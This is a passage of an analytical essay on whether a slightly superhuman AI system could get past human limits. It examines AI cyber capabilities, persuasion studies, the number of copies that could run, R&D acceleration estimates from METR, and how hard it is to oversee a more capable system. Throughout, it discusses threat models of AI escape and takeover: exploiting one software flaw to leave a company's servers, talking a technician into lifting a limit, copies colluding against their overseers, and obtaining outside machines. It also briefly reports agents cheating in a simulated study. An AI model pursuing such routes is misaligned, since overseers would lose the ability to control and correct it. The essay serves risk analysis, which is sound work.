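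Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point with numbered levels of capability. It may take level 30 to dominate a country at level 15, with no single step in between making the difference. People who want to race seem to imagine instead a level at which AI defeats everyone below it, even a rival one level behind. If dominance does require a large lead, the leader would have to stay far ahead, which is hard when rivals can steal a model, train their own on its outputs or sabotage the project. On a separate five-level scale of computer security, they put AI companies at about level two or three, and stopping a determined state requires level five.

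This argument doesn't rule out a decisive lead. Fifteen steps can add up to one even if no single step is decisive, and if AI speeds up its own development, a rival might fall fifteen levels behind before its spies or generals could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it an open question how large a lead is achievable. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI and are much more pessimistic about AI in general, also say that more research is needed on how a country would convert a lead in AI into a decisive advantage (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). They point out that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace only while countries can see into each other's projects.

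The gradual-steps argument is fairly reassuring about an AI system slightly better than the best humans. If such a system escaped, it would face nuclear-armed states whose own AI was perhaps one step behind, and it would be unlikely to overpower them. It might do better by making itself useful to one of them.

The race could weaken the limits long before any country won it. A government that fears falling behind has less reason to wait for safety tests, and it may want to hide its systems from outside inspectors. Katzke and Futerman add that a leap fast enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be the hardest kind to control. The country that made it would then have a system in its own data centres that could defeat its own army.

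## What present AI systems' superior skills have won in practice

AI systems already do some intellectual work better than nearly all people, and what this skill has achieved in practice varies a great deal from field to field. The most evidence comes from computer security, which also matters most here because many limits on AI are software.

### Codes

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message came from its supposed sender. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

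The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest key size, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of what made HAWK attractive. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026), the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

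Comparing Mythos's 60 hours with the reviewers' two years overstates its lead. The reviewers had other work, while several copies of Mythos worked on HAWK together. An Anthropic researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, though not in this branch of cryptography, helped the copies keep track of their ideas. Mythos seems to have done what a very good cryptographer could have done but hadn't. People have also broken candidate standards late in the process, including an earlier one, SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

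The attack gave nobody access to anything, because no product used HAWK. Anthropic's second result, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, gave no access either. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and Mythos made the best attack of its type on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. An attacker would still need the encrypted forms of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) describes the two results as very different in quality.

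Mythos at first made little effort to improve on the AES attacks because it judged that nothing easy was left to find. The researcher had to tell it several times to look for something new and not to switch to another cipher. The discovery then took about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

### Software flaws

Most break-ins exploit mistakes in programs without breaking any encryption. An attacker has to find a flaw and then turn it into a working exploit, two different skills that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses separately.

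Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen tests that mostly measure the second skill. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These leads are over other AI models, not people. If the trend continued, an ordinary new model would match Mythos Preview about seven months later.

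The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model, and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so the companies were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

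After the maintainers of the software library curl had searched it with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but noted that it had found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges better which flaws are serious.

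In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described a larger advance. The company could not rule out "critical" capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

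On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met this threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it also tested Astra on 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced security skills.

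These tests show what a model can do when someone points it at a target, but it is harder to tell how it would do against people defending themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But as the reporter Tom Quinn pointed out, the British institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

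In at least one real case, OpenAI's agents, running without their usual safeguards, breached the company Hugging Face. According to Carrier Management (2026), the breach took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks.

### How many flaws attackers use

Better tools for finding software flaws do not necessarily lead to successful attacks. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. By another count, 48,150 were published in all of 2025. VulnCheck thinks AI accounts for most of the increase, but the share of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited was still about 1.4%.

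The share of security flaws that attackers exploit has been steady only within 2026. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows that it fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, so these flaws were no more likely than others to be used in attacks.

Because the total is growing, a steady share still means more exploited flaws. VulnCheck had counted 1,363 newly exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November, compared with 884 for all of 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). The increase seems to have come mostly after June, since Garrity counted 495 in the first six months, which leaves about 870 for the next four and a half. If VulnCheck counted both periods in the same way, the monthly rate more than doubled.

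Other counts differ. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites research by the networking company Cisco, which found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while those on a US government list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows only 674 newly listed exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026. It also warns against dividing exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations may now publish records, which would raise the number of published flaws even if software had not become less safe.

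Most attackers probably already knew of more flaws than they had time to exploit, so learning of others would have helped them little. Garrity's figures fit this explanation. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in the first halves of 2024 and 2025. Microsoft published fixes for 1,415 flaws in October, only one of which attackers had already exploited.

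The speed of attacks has changed more clearly. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Recorded Future, a security firm quoted in Carrier Management, puts the average at 24 hours, down from 72. The two firms must be measuring very different sets of flaws, but both found that defenders now have less time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

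The 1.4% figure offers limited reassurance to a company running a capable AI system, because it describes what criminals did with software flaws worldwide. A system trying to leave the company's servers would need only one usable flaw in the software around it, possibly one that no human attacker had thought worth exploiting.

### The wait for repairs

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and often get them first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing to provide this head start. In principle, they could find and fix security flaws before any attacker had an equally good model.

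Finding the flaws has proved easier than getting them fixed. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for open-source software listed 37,966 possible flaws on 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about 12%. At least 28,000 possible flaws had been neither reviewed nor reported.

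VulnCheck's more critical *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and only 15 more fixes since September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared these claims with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that only part of the criticism holds. The dashboard also omits any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products. But even by Anthropic's figure, nearly nine in ten reported flaws were still unfixed.

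If attackers eventually exploited 1.4% of the 4,458 flaws that maintainers knew about but had not fixed, that would be about 62 flaws. The details of most of the unfixed flaws are still secret, so attackers would have to find them independently, which gets easier as similar models spread.

Fixing flaws is slow because people have to confirm each one, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and persuade users to install it. Many of the maintainers who do this work are volunteers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The curl project now takes reports of minor flaws in public so that more people can help. The US cybersecurity agency tells federal bodies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. The rule is sensible,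 but it doesn't provide anyone to do the work.

### Persuasion

An AI system could also get past a limit by talking someone into lifting it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest randomised studies of AI persuasion, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, discussed it with a model trying to change their minds, and rated it again.

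When the researchers combined the most effective training and instructions, the models moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. In the conversations they followed up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. If the 16-point shift faded at the same rate, about 6 points would remain. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and they also made more false ones.

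*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) directly compared how well AI and humans persuade people. In the experiment, 1,242 people took an online quiz while a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The human partners earned a bonus if they succeeded. Quiz takers followed the model's suggestion about 68% of the time and the human's about 60%.

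An eight-point lead would matter to a swindler with a million targets, but it would matter less against one technician who has been told never to connect a certain cable, and not at all if the technician isn't allowed to talk to the system. The quiz takers also had little reason to be suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, but people lose very little by changing their minds about a policy or a quiz question.

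Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* that a conversation with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposition voters was about 10 points. These effects are larger than those of typical campaign advertisements. In a real campaign, however, voters hear from more than one side, the other party could use a model as well, and a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its model.

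All these studies used models that are now well out of date. Newer ones may be more persuasive, but the same obstacles would remain.

### Forecasting

Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. On the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench in October 2025, the best human forecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101, which is the 20% gap that *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites. The square roots of these scores put the typical miss at about 28 percentage points for the humans and about 32 for the model.

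A system built specially for forecasting soon did better. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report in *AIA Forecaster* that their system equalled the best human forecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, it did worse than the market price. Averaging its forecasts with the price beat the price alone, so its forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, and some may now be better than the best humans at forecasting.

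Even a small lead in forecasting can be worth a lot if the forecaster can use it repeatedly. Suppose a market prices an event at 50%, and a forecaster knows that the true chance is 55%. If the forecaster bets a tenth of their money on each such event, their money grows by about 0.5% per bet on average over the long run and doubles after about 140 bets.

But market prices rarely stay that wrong 140 times. Large bets move the price, and other traders with similar models look for the same mistakes. Many of the most important forecasts, such as whether a war will start, don't allow a series of quick bets. The questions also take weeks or years to resolve, so a forecaster is slow to find out whether it has a lead.

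### Running a shop and negotiating

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to below $800 (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to anyone who asked.

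Newer models with better record-keeping mostly stopped losing money in a second phase later that year, but they were still easy to manipulate. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars* (Stern, 2025) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded a similar AI shopkeeper to give away nearly all its stock, including a games console.

Claude surely knew more about retail theory than most shopkeepers, but it couldn't keep to a purpose for weeks while friendly people tried to talk it out of its money. Its training had made it eager to help, so a misaligned system might be less generous. Still, a system that people can persuade to give away a PlayStation isn't yet the capable strategist that the pessimistic argument assumes.

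Negotiation has been easier to test at scale. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm negotiators did better overall, and dominant ones were good at taking a larger share of the available value. A skilled negotiator is still limited by the other side's ability to walk away. For example, a negotiator who wins 60% of every deal but frightens off half of the partners ends up with 30% of the possible value, less than one who settles for 45% and closes nearly every deal.

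### Ordinary professional work

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own research. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one, analysing a data centre.

When Epoch AI's staff graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and have trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so they couldn't fix these problems by checking their own work.

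One research group's tasks are a small sample, and Epoch AI's standard may be high. Still, OpenAI judged that an Astra model could break into well-protected computer systems without help, while a model from the same line couldn't write a research memo that its reader would accept from a colleague.

Such uneven abilities help some limits hold and weaken others. Suppose an escape takes four steps, and a system has a 95% chance of success at each of three but only 40% at the fourth, perhaps because it involves running a business for months. Its overall chance is about 34%, mostly because of the fourth step. If there are instead four separate ways out, each needing a different skill, the system can choose the one it is best at. Engineers therefore can't rely on a system's average ability and need to know whether escaping its limits takes several different skills or any one of them.

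### Where skill became advantage most directly

The table ranks the fields by how directly the AI systems' greater skill led to a practical result. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured success in all of them on one scale.

| Field | How soon the system learns whether it succeeded | Physical action needed | Opponents with the same tools | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking codes | Hours, if the attack can run | None | Few at first | Designers withdrew HAWK |
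| Software flaws | Seconds to hours | None | Many, often with earlier access | Many flaws found, few exploited |
| Persuasion | Minutes for an opinion, months for an election | None | Rival campaigns | Moderate shifts that partly fade |
| Forecasting | Days to years | None | Other traders and forecasters | Level with the best humans by 2025 |
| Professional work | Days, and only from an expert reader | Little | Few | Useful drafts below an employee's standard |
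| Running a shop | Weeks | Some | Few, but customers push back | Losses, then roughly breaking even |

Fast feedback seems to explain most of the order. A program that tries to recover a key either recovers it or doesn't, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep what works. Developers can also reward success automatically in training. A research memo has no such test. Mythos made slower progress where it couldn't run its attack from start to finish, as with AES, and people took longer to believe the result.

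Nearly all these fields are digital, so the need for physical action explains less here than in Luuk's simulations. Even the shop had people to stock its shelves, and it lost money because of bad decisions, not slow deliveries.

Opponents with the same tools matter most in the middle rows of the table, where AI is good enough to win something. They don't explain the poor results in the two lowest rows, where the models weren't better than competent people. We can't learn from those rows whether superior skill would have given the models an advantage. A model that did surpass Epoch AI's researchers might be extremely useful, and might also gain influence quickly, since nobody would be working against it.

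The fields where AI does best are also the ones that limits on AI rely on most, because passwords, isolated servers and access rules all depend on software. Engineers have one advantage over the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. They can use the previous model to look for flaws in their own safeguards and fix them before they switch on the new one. This helps less if they switch on the new model before the repairs are finished.

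## Whether the margin would be small, and for how long

A company with a slightly superhuman model will probably run thousands of copies of it, so the total advantage could be large even if each copy is only 5% better than the best engineer. Each copy's lead might also soon grow beyond 5%.

### The advantages of being software

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that AI has over human brains simply because it is digital. All six grow as computers improve. The table applies their list to the people who oversee a system.

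| Advantage | What it could mean for overseers |
|---|---|
| Faster reading and writing | Work piles up faster than anyone can read it |
| Faster thinking | The system may finish before anyone reacts |
| Larger working memory | It can keep a whole project in view, while each engineer knows a part |
| Moving between computers | Switching off one machine may not stop it |
| Exact copying, memories included | Thousands of copies can start work the same day |
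| Sharing experience directly | What one copy learns, the others can soon know |

A team of AIs could have an advantage over a human team without being cleverer than people. Human projects often stall because only one employee understands some part of the work, and training another takes years. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on AI that modestly exceeds human ability, points out that a team of AIs could copy the member who understands it.

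A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. If a system does 5% more per hour than the best engineer, and a company runs 1,000 copies without a break, they do the work of

1,000 × 1.05 × 168/40 = 4,410

such engineers, provided the work divides neatly among them. The 5% margin accounts for only 210 of the 4,410. The rest comes from numbers and long hours.

A small margin can also grow within a single project. Second Thoughts describes large projects as plans within plans. In its example, a weak programmer needs twice as many steps and takes twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. By the same reasoning, a 5% edge at each of five levels of planning makes the whole project go about 28% faster.

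The overseers also benefit from the system being digital. They can pause it for as long as they like or go back to an earlier version, which no manager can do with an employee.

### How many copies there could be

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained it can run many copies afterwards. Holden Karnofsky estimated on his blog Cold Takes that whoever builds the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

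The estimate is a ratio, so it depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If training took 10³⁰ calculations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ a second, the computers could run about 320 million copies for a year. If each copy needed a hundred times as much because it thought at length before acting, the computers could run about 3.2 million. Karnofsky also assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, when computers would be more powerful.

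The number of copies would then grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective computing power, which counts improvements in software as if they were extra hardware. By their estimates, each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much hardware, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and software needs about a third of the computing for the same result. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10.

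If each copy keeps needing the same effective computing power, 1,000 copies become 10,000 after one year and a million after three. The number doubles every

12 × log 2 / log 10 ≈ 3.6 months.

Much of this growth comes from spending more money. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software alone cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work at least fourfold a year. A company with a constant budget could therefore go from running 1,000 copies of an AI system to about 4,000 in a year. The prices customers pay for a given level of performance have fallen faster, by 5 to 13 times a year, but some of that drop comes from price competition.

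### What the growth figure leaves out

Companies usually want the newest model, which may be larger. If each copy needs five times as much computing power as a copy of the old model, a tenfold increase in computing power gives the company only twice as many copies. This could help the overseers, because the same computers could run five copies of the old model for every copy of the new one.

Larger groups are also harder to coordinate. A group of 10,000 has about a hundred times as many pairs of members as a group of 1,000, so its members can't all keep track of one another. AI systems would probably coordinate better than people because they can exchange information much faster. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might talk to every employee and do without most middle managers. But human groups also benefit from different specialists, and nobody knows how much a group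 of near-identical copies would gain from working together.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of missing a flaw. Three independent reviewers would all miss it 0.1% of the time, but three copies with the same blind spot would all miss it 10% of the time. The trick that beat one copy of KataGo would presumably work against a thousand. Shared blind spots make a large group of copies less formidable than one would expect from its size, but they also make copies of one model poor checks on each other.

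Some work takes the same time however many copies of an AI system are assigned to it. If developing a battery takes two months of thinking and eight months of waiting for test cells to age, thinking ten times faster cuts the total from 10 months to 8.2. Extra copies could test more designs at once if somebody built more test cells, but the cells would not age any faster.

### Which side the copies are on

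Karnofsky's argument depends on AI systems coordinating with one another against people. He considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so none could overpower the rest. He replies that this balance doesn't help if the AI systems have more in common with each other than with their owners. In that case, the relevant comparison is between all AIs and all humans, in number and resources.

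But the reply doesn't show that the AI systems would be on the same side. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, and 1,000 of them want to get past its limits. If the other 9,000 would report them, the company is much safer than if it had run only the 1,000. If all 10,000 want to get past the limits, the company can rely only on its staff and whatever other AI it can trust.

Copies of one model come from the same training, so they probably have similar aims. If there is a 10% chance that the training went wrong, a company running 10,000 copies should expect a 10% chance that all of them are bad and a 90% chance that none are, rather than 1,000 bad copies. An older model, or one from another company, gives the overseers some protection against all the copies being bad, although similar training methods could produce similar faults.

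Even so, AI agents don't always act together. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which cheating spread among a group of agents working on mathematical problems. Some agents exposed the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The study's researchers thought these agents could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish it or reach the experimenters. This is only one simulated case, but giving every copy a way to report the others seems an easy precaution.

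Copies also need computers. A company decides how many copies run on its own servers, but a system that escaped would have to obtain machines elsewhere. Cold Takes suggests that human allies might provide them, and that a modest amount of property could house a huge population of copies. That is more plausible if a copy fits on one ordinary server than if it needs a rack of specialised chips.

### How fast the models are improving

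Even a company that ran only one copy would have to ask how long that copy's successors would stay close to human ability. The most detailed public evidence on the pace of improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

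According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

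METR publicly relied on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the models make about as much progress in one year as they previously made in two.

Other ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

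METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training does not explain it. But Anthropic also uses computers to test research ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in this research computing brings AI's share below half. He uses a model in which

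software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If AI quadruples the labour and nothing else changes, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research computing, progress is four times as fast, and AI's labour accounts for only about half of the speed-up. This would be somewhat reassuring, because governments can restrict the supply of computing more easily than the supply of good ideas.

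### What METR could not publish

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redactions. Outsiders therefore can't check the central conclusion. The redacted evidence might not settle the matter either, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

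*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't see what METR examined to reach that view, though those details would be especially useful for judging how long a small margin might last.

Even a precise figure would describe the pace of improvement, not the size of the margin over humans. It also covers tasks with clear answers, and the same models still fall short of Epoch AI's own staff at ordinary research work. Models are also reaching the top of the benchmarks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they went from about 20% success in 2024 on a test of reproducing published research to saturating it fifteen months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in a later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude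 that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. People might therefore notice only afterwards that the margin had stopped being small.

They might also hear about it late. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

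### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

In Good's intelligence explosion, each machine designs a better one. But each advance may also make the next one harder to find. Suppose the margin stays small until AI has made as much progress as it once made in four years. At twice the old pace, the first year's worth takes six months. If each year's worth of progress then makes research s times as fast and the next discoveries h times as hard, the nth year's worth takes

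6 × (h/s)^(n−1) months.

With s = 2, the result depends very strongly on h.

| How much harder each year's worth makes the next | Time for four years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| No harder (h = 1) | 11 months |
| 1.5 times as hard | 16 months |
| Twice as hard | 24 months |
| Three times as hard | 49 months |

In the top row, the steps take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never exceeds a year. This is the mathematical "singularity", in which infinite progress happens in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues expect real growth to slow down well before that point, but nobody knows when. In the bottom row, progress slows with every step, and the whole period lasts slightly longer than it would have at the old pace.

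Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks a very fast outcome is plausible. Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must already be getting much more than twice as much done. Software is only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and research computing matter equally, making software progress three times as fast with the same computing takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra estimates a tenfold gain in labour, with wide uncertainty, and warns that it could grow quickly as the models improve.

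Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's estimate of tenfold. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Cotra's estimate also assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration. If extra research computing caused much of it, as Tadepalli argues, a smaller gain in labour would be enough to explain it.

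In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put the question to Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself very quickly on a fixed stock of computers. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Even Erdil's figure is high enough that a company shouldn't plan on having years to get used to a slightly superhuman system.

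### What could slow it down

Research tends to get harder over time. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that a company could multiply its AI researchers by 18 in little more than a year at the same cost. That figure assumes the tenfold yearly growth rate, which they acknowledge includes extra spending on hardware. At fourfold growth it would take about two years, still far quicker than training people.

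But the new researchers would have to share the existing computers. In Tadepalli's formula, with no extra computing, ten times the labour makes software progress only 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it about 13 times as fast. Better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, but larger models tend to need larger experiments. More computers would help, but making them requires factories, electricity and time.

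Physical work slows progress further. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests judging AI's progress by how much it speeds up fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress at the old pace these fields would make each year if AI did all the intellectual work. She suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon are relaxed about it because they think this number would stay low. But improving AI software is mostly digital work, so slow physical tests would hold it back less.

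AI might also run short of new concepts. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model would reason its way to general relativity if its training text contained only the science known before Newton. If AI learns mainly to recombine human ideas, each copy might stay near the human level until it could form new concepts from observations and test them in the physical world. This would keep the margin small only for single copies, since large groups of fast copies could still become much more capable than people.

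### A modest margin as a lasting stage

Second Thoughts predicts that AI will spend years, "if not decades", only modestly ahead of people at most valuable work. Even a million copies of Einstein on one project would spend much of their time on routine tasks or waiting for results. The essay also suggests AI may have less room to surpass people in open-ended work than in narrow tasks. Computers beat people by an astronomical factor at multiplying large numbers, but by much less at chess. When the essay appeared, they couldn't match a competent person at writing software.

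That last comparison is out of date. AI has since ported a program of about 500,000 lines to another language in under two weeks, so people's lead in software was temporary, which the essay said was possible. The argument about waiting has held up better. The essay also leaves open whether highly intelligent AI would speed up AI research by a factor of three or a thousand, and its forecast of a long stage is much more convincing if the factor is three.

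Even if AI stayed only slightly ahead of the best humans overall for a long time, it might pass through that stage quickly at some tasks. According to the essay, a model that is slightly too weak for a task makes a complicated plan and gets stuck, while a slightly stronger one finds a simple plan and finishes quickly. AI can therefore go from incompetent to highly competent at a task in a single generation. The average margin might rise slowly for years while the margin at particular tasks jumped, and whether a limit holds depends on particular tasks. For example, AI might take years to become better than a company's managers at running the business, but need only one new release to understand the company's security system better than the people who built it.

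## Whether people can check work by a more capable system

An overseer doesn't have to match a system's ability if checking the work is easier than doing it. Reading logs, testing models before release and using AI for safety research all rely on this to some extent. Some kinds of work would be no harder to check even if the system were vastly more capable than the overseer, but there are other kinds that people struggle to check even when the work was done by their equals.

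### When checking is easier than doing

Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 do, no matter how clever the person or machine that found them was. Similarly, if an AI system writes a formal proof in a language designed for the purpose, a simple program can check every step, however much ingenuity the proof required.

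Tests offer a weaker guarantee for ordinary programs, because they cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Even a perfect check may check for the wrong thing. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities for AI safety, distinguishes verifying that a system meets its specification from validating that the specification meets people's needs. For example, engineers could verify that a system can't reach any account on their list, but have left an account off the list.

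Checking can also take longer than doing, as it did with Mythos Preview's attack on the weakened AES cipher.

Strategies and research plans are harder still to check. The only sure way to check a five-year business plan is to follow it for five years, and even then the directors won't know how a different plan would have turned out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if it has clear standards of success and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down a rule for it. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are the ones people systematically misjudge.

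Most nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because later work kept exposing mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't count on this, because they might discover their mistake only after releasing a misaligned system.

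### Four games between overseers and stronger models

Engels and colleagues also used their three-phase curve, which relates general ability to skill at a game, to study oversight. They had up to 14 language models play four games in which one side acts as overseer and the other tries to defeat it. Each model got two Elo ratings per game, one for each role.

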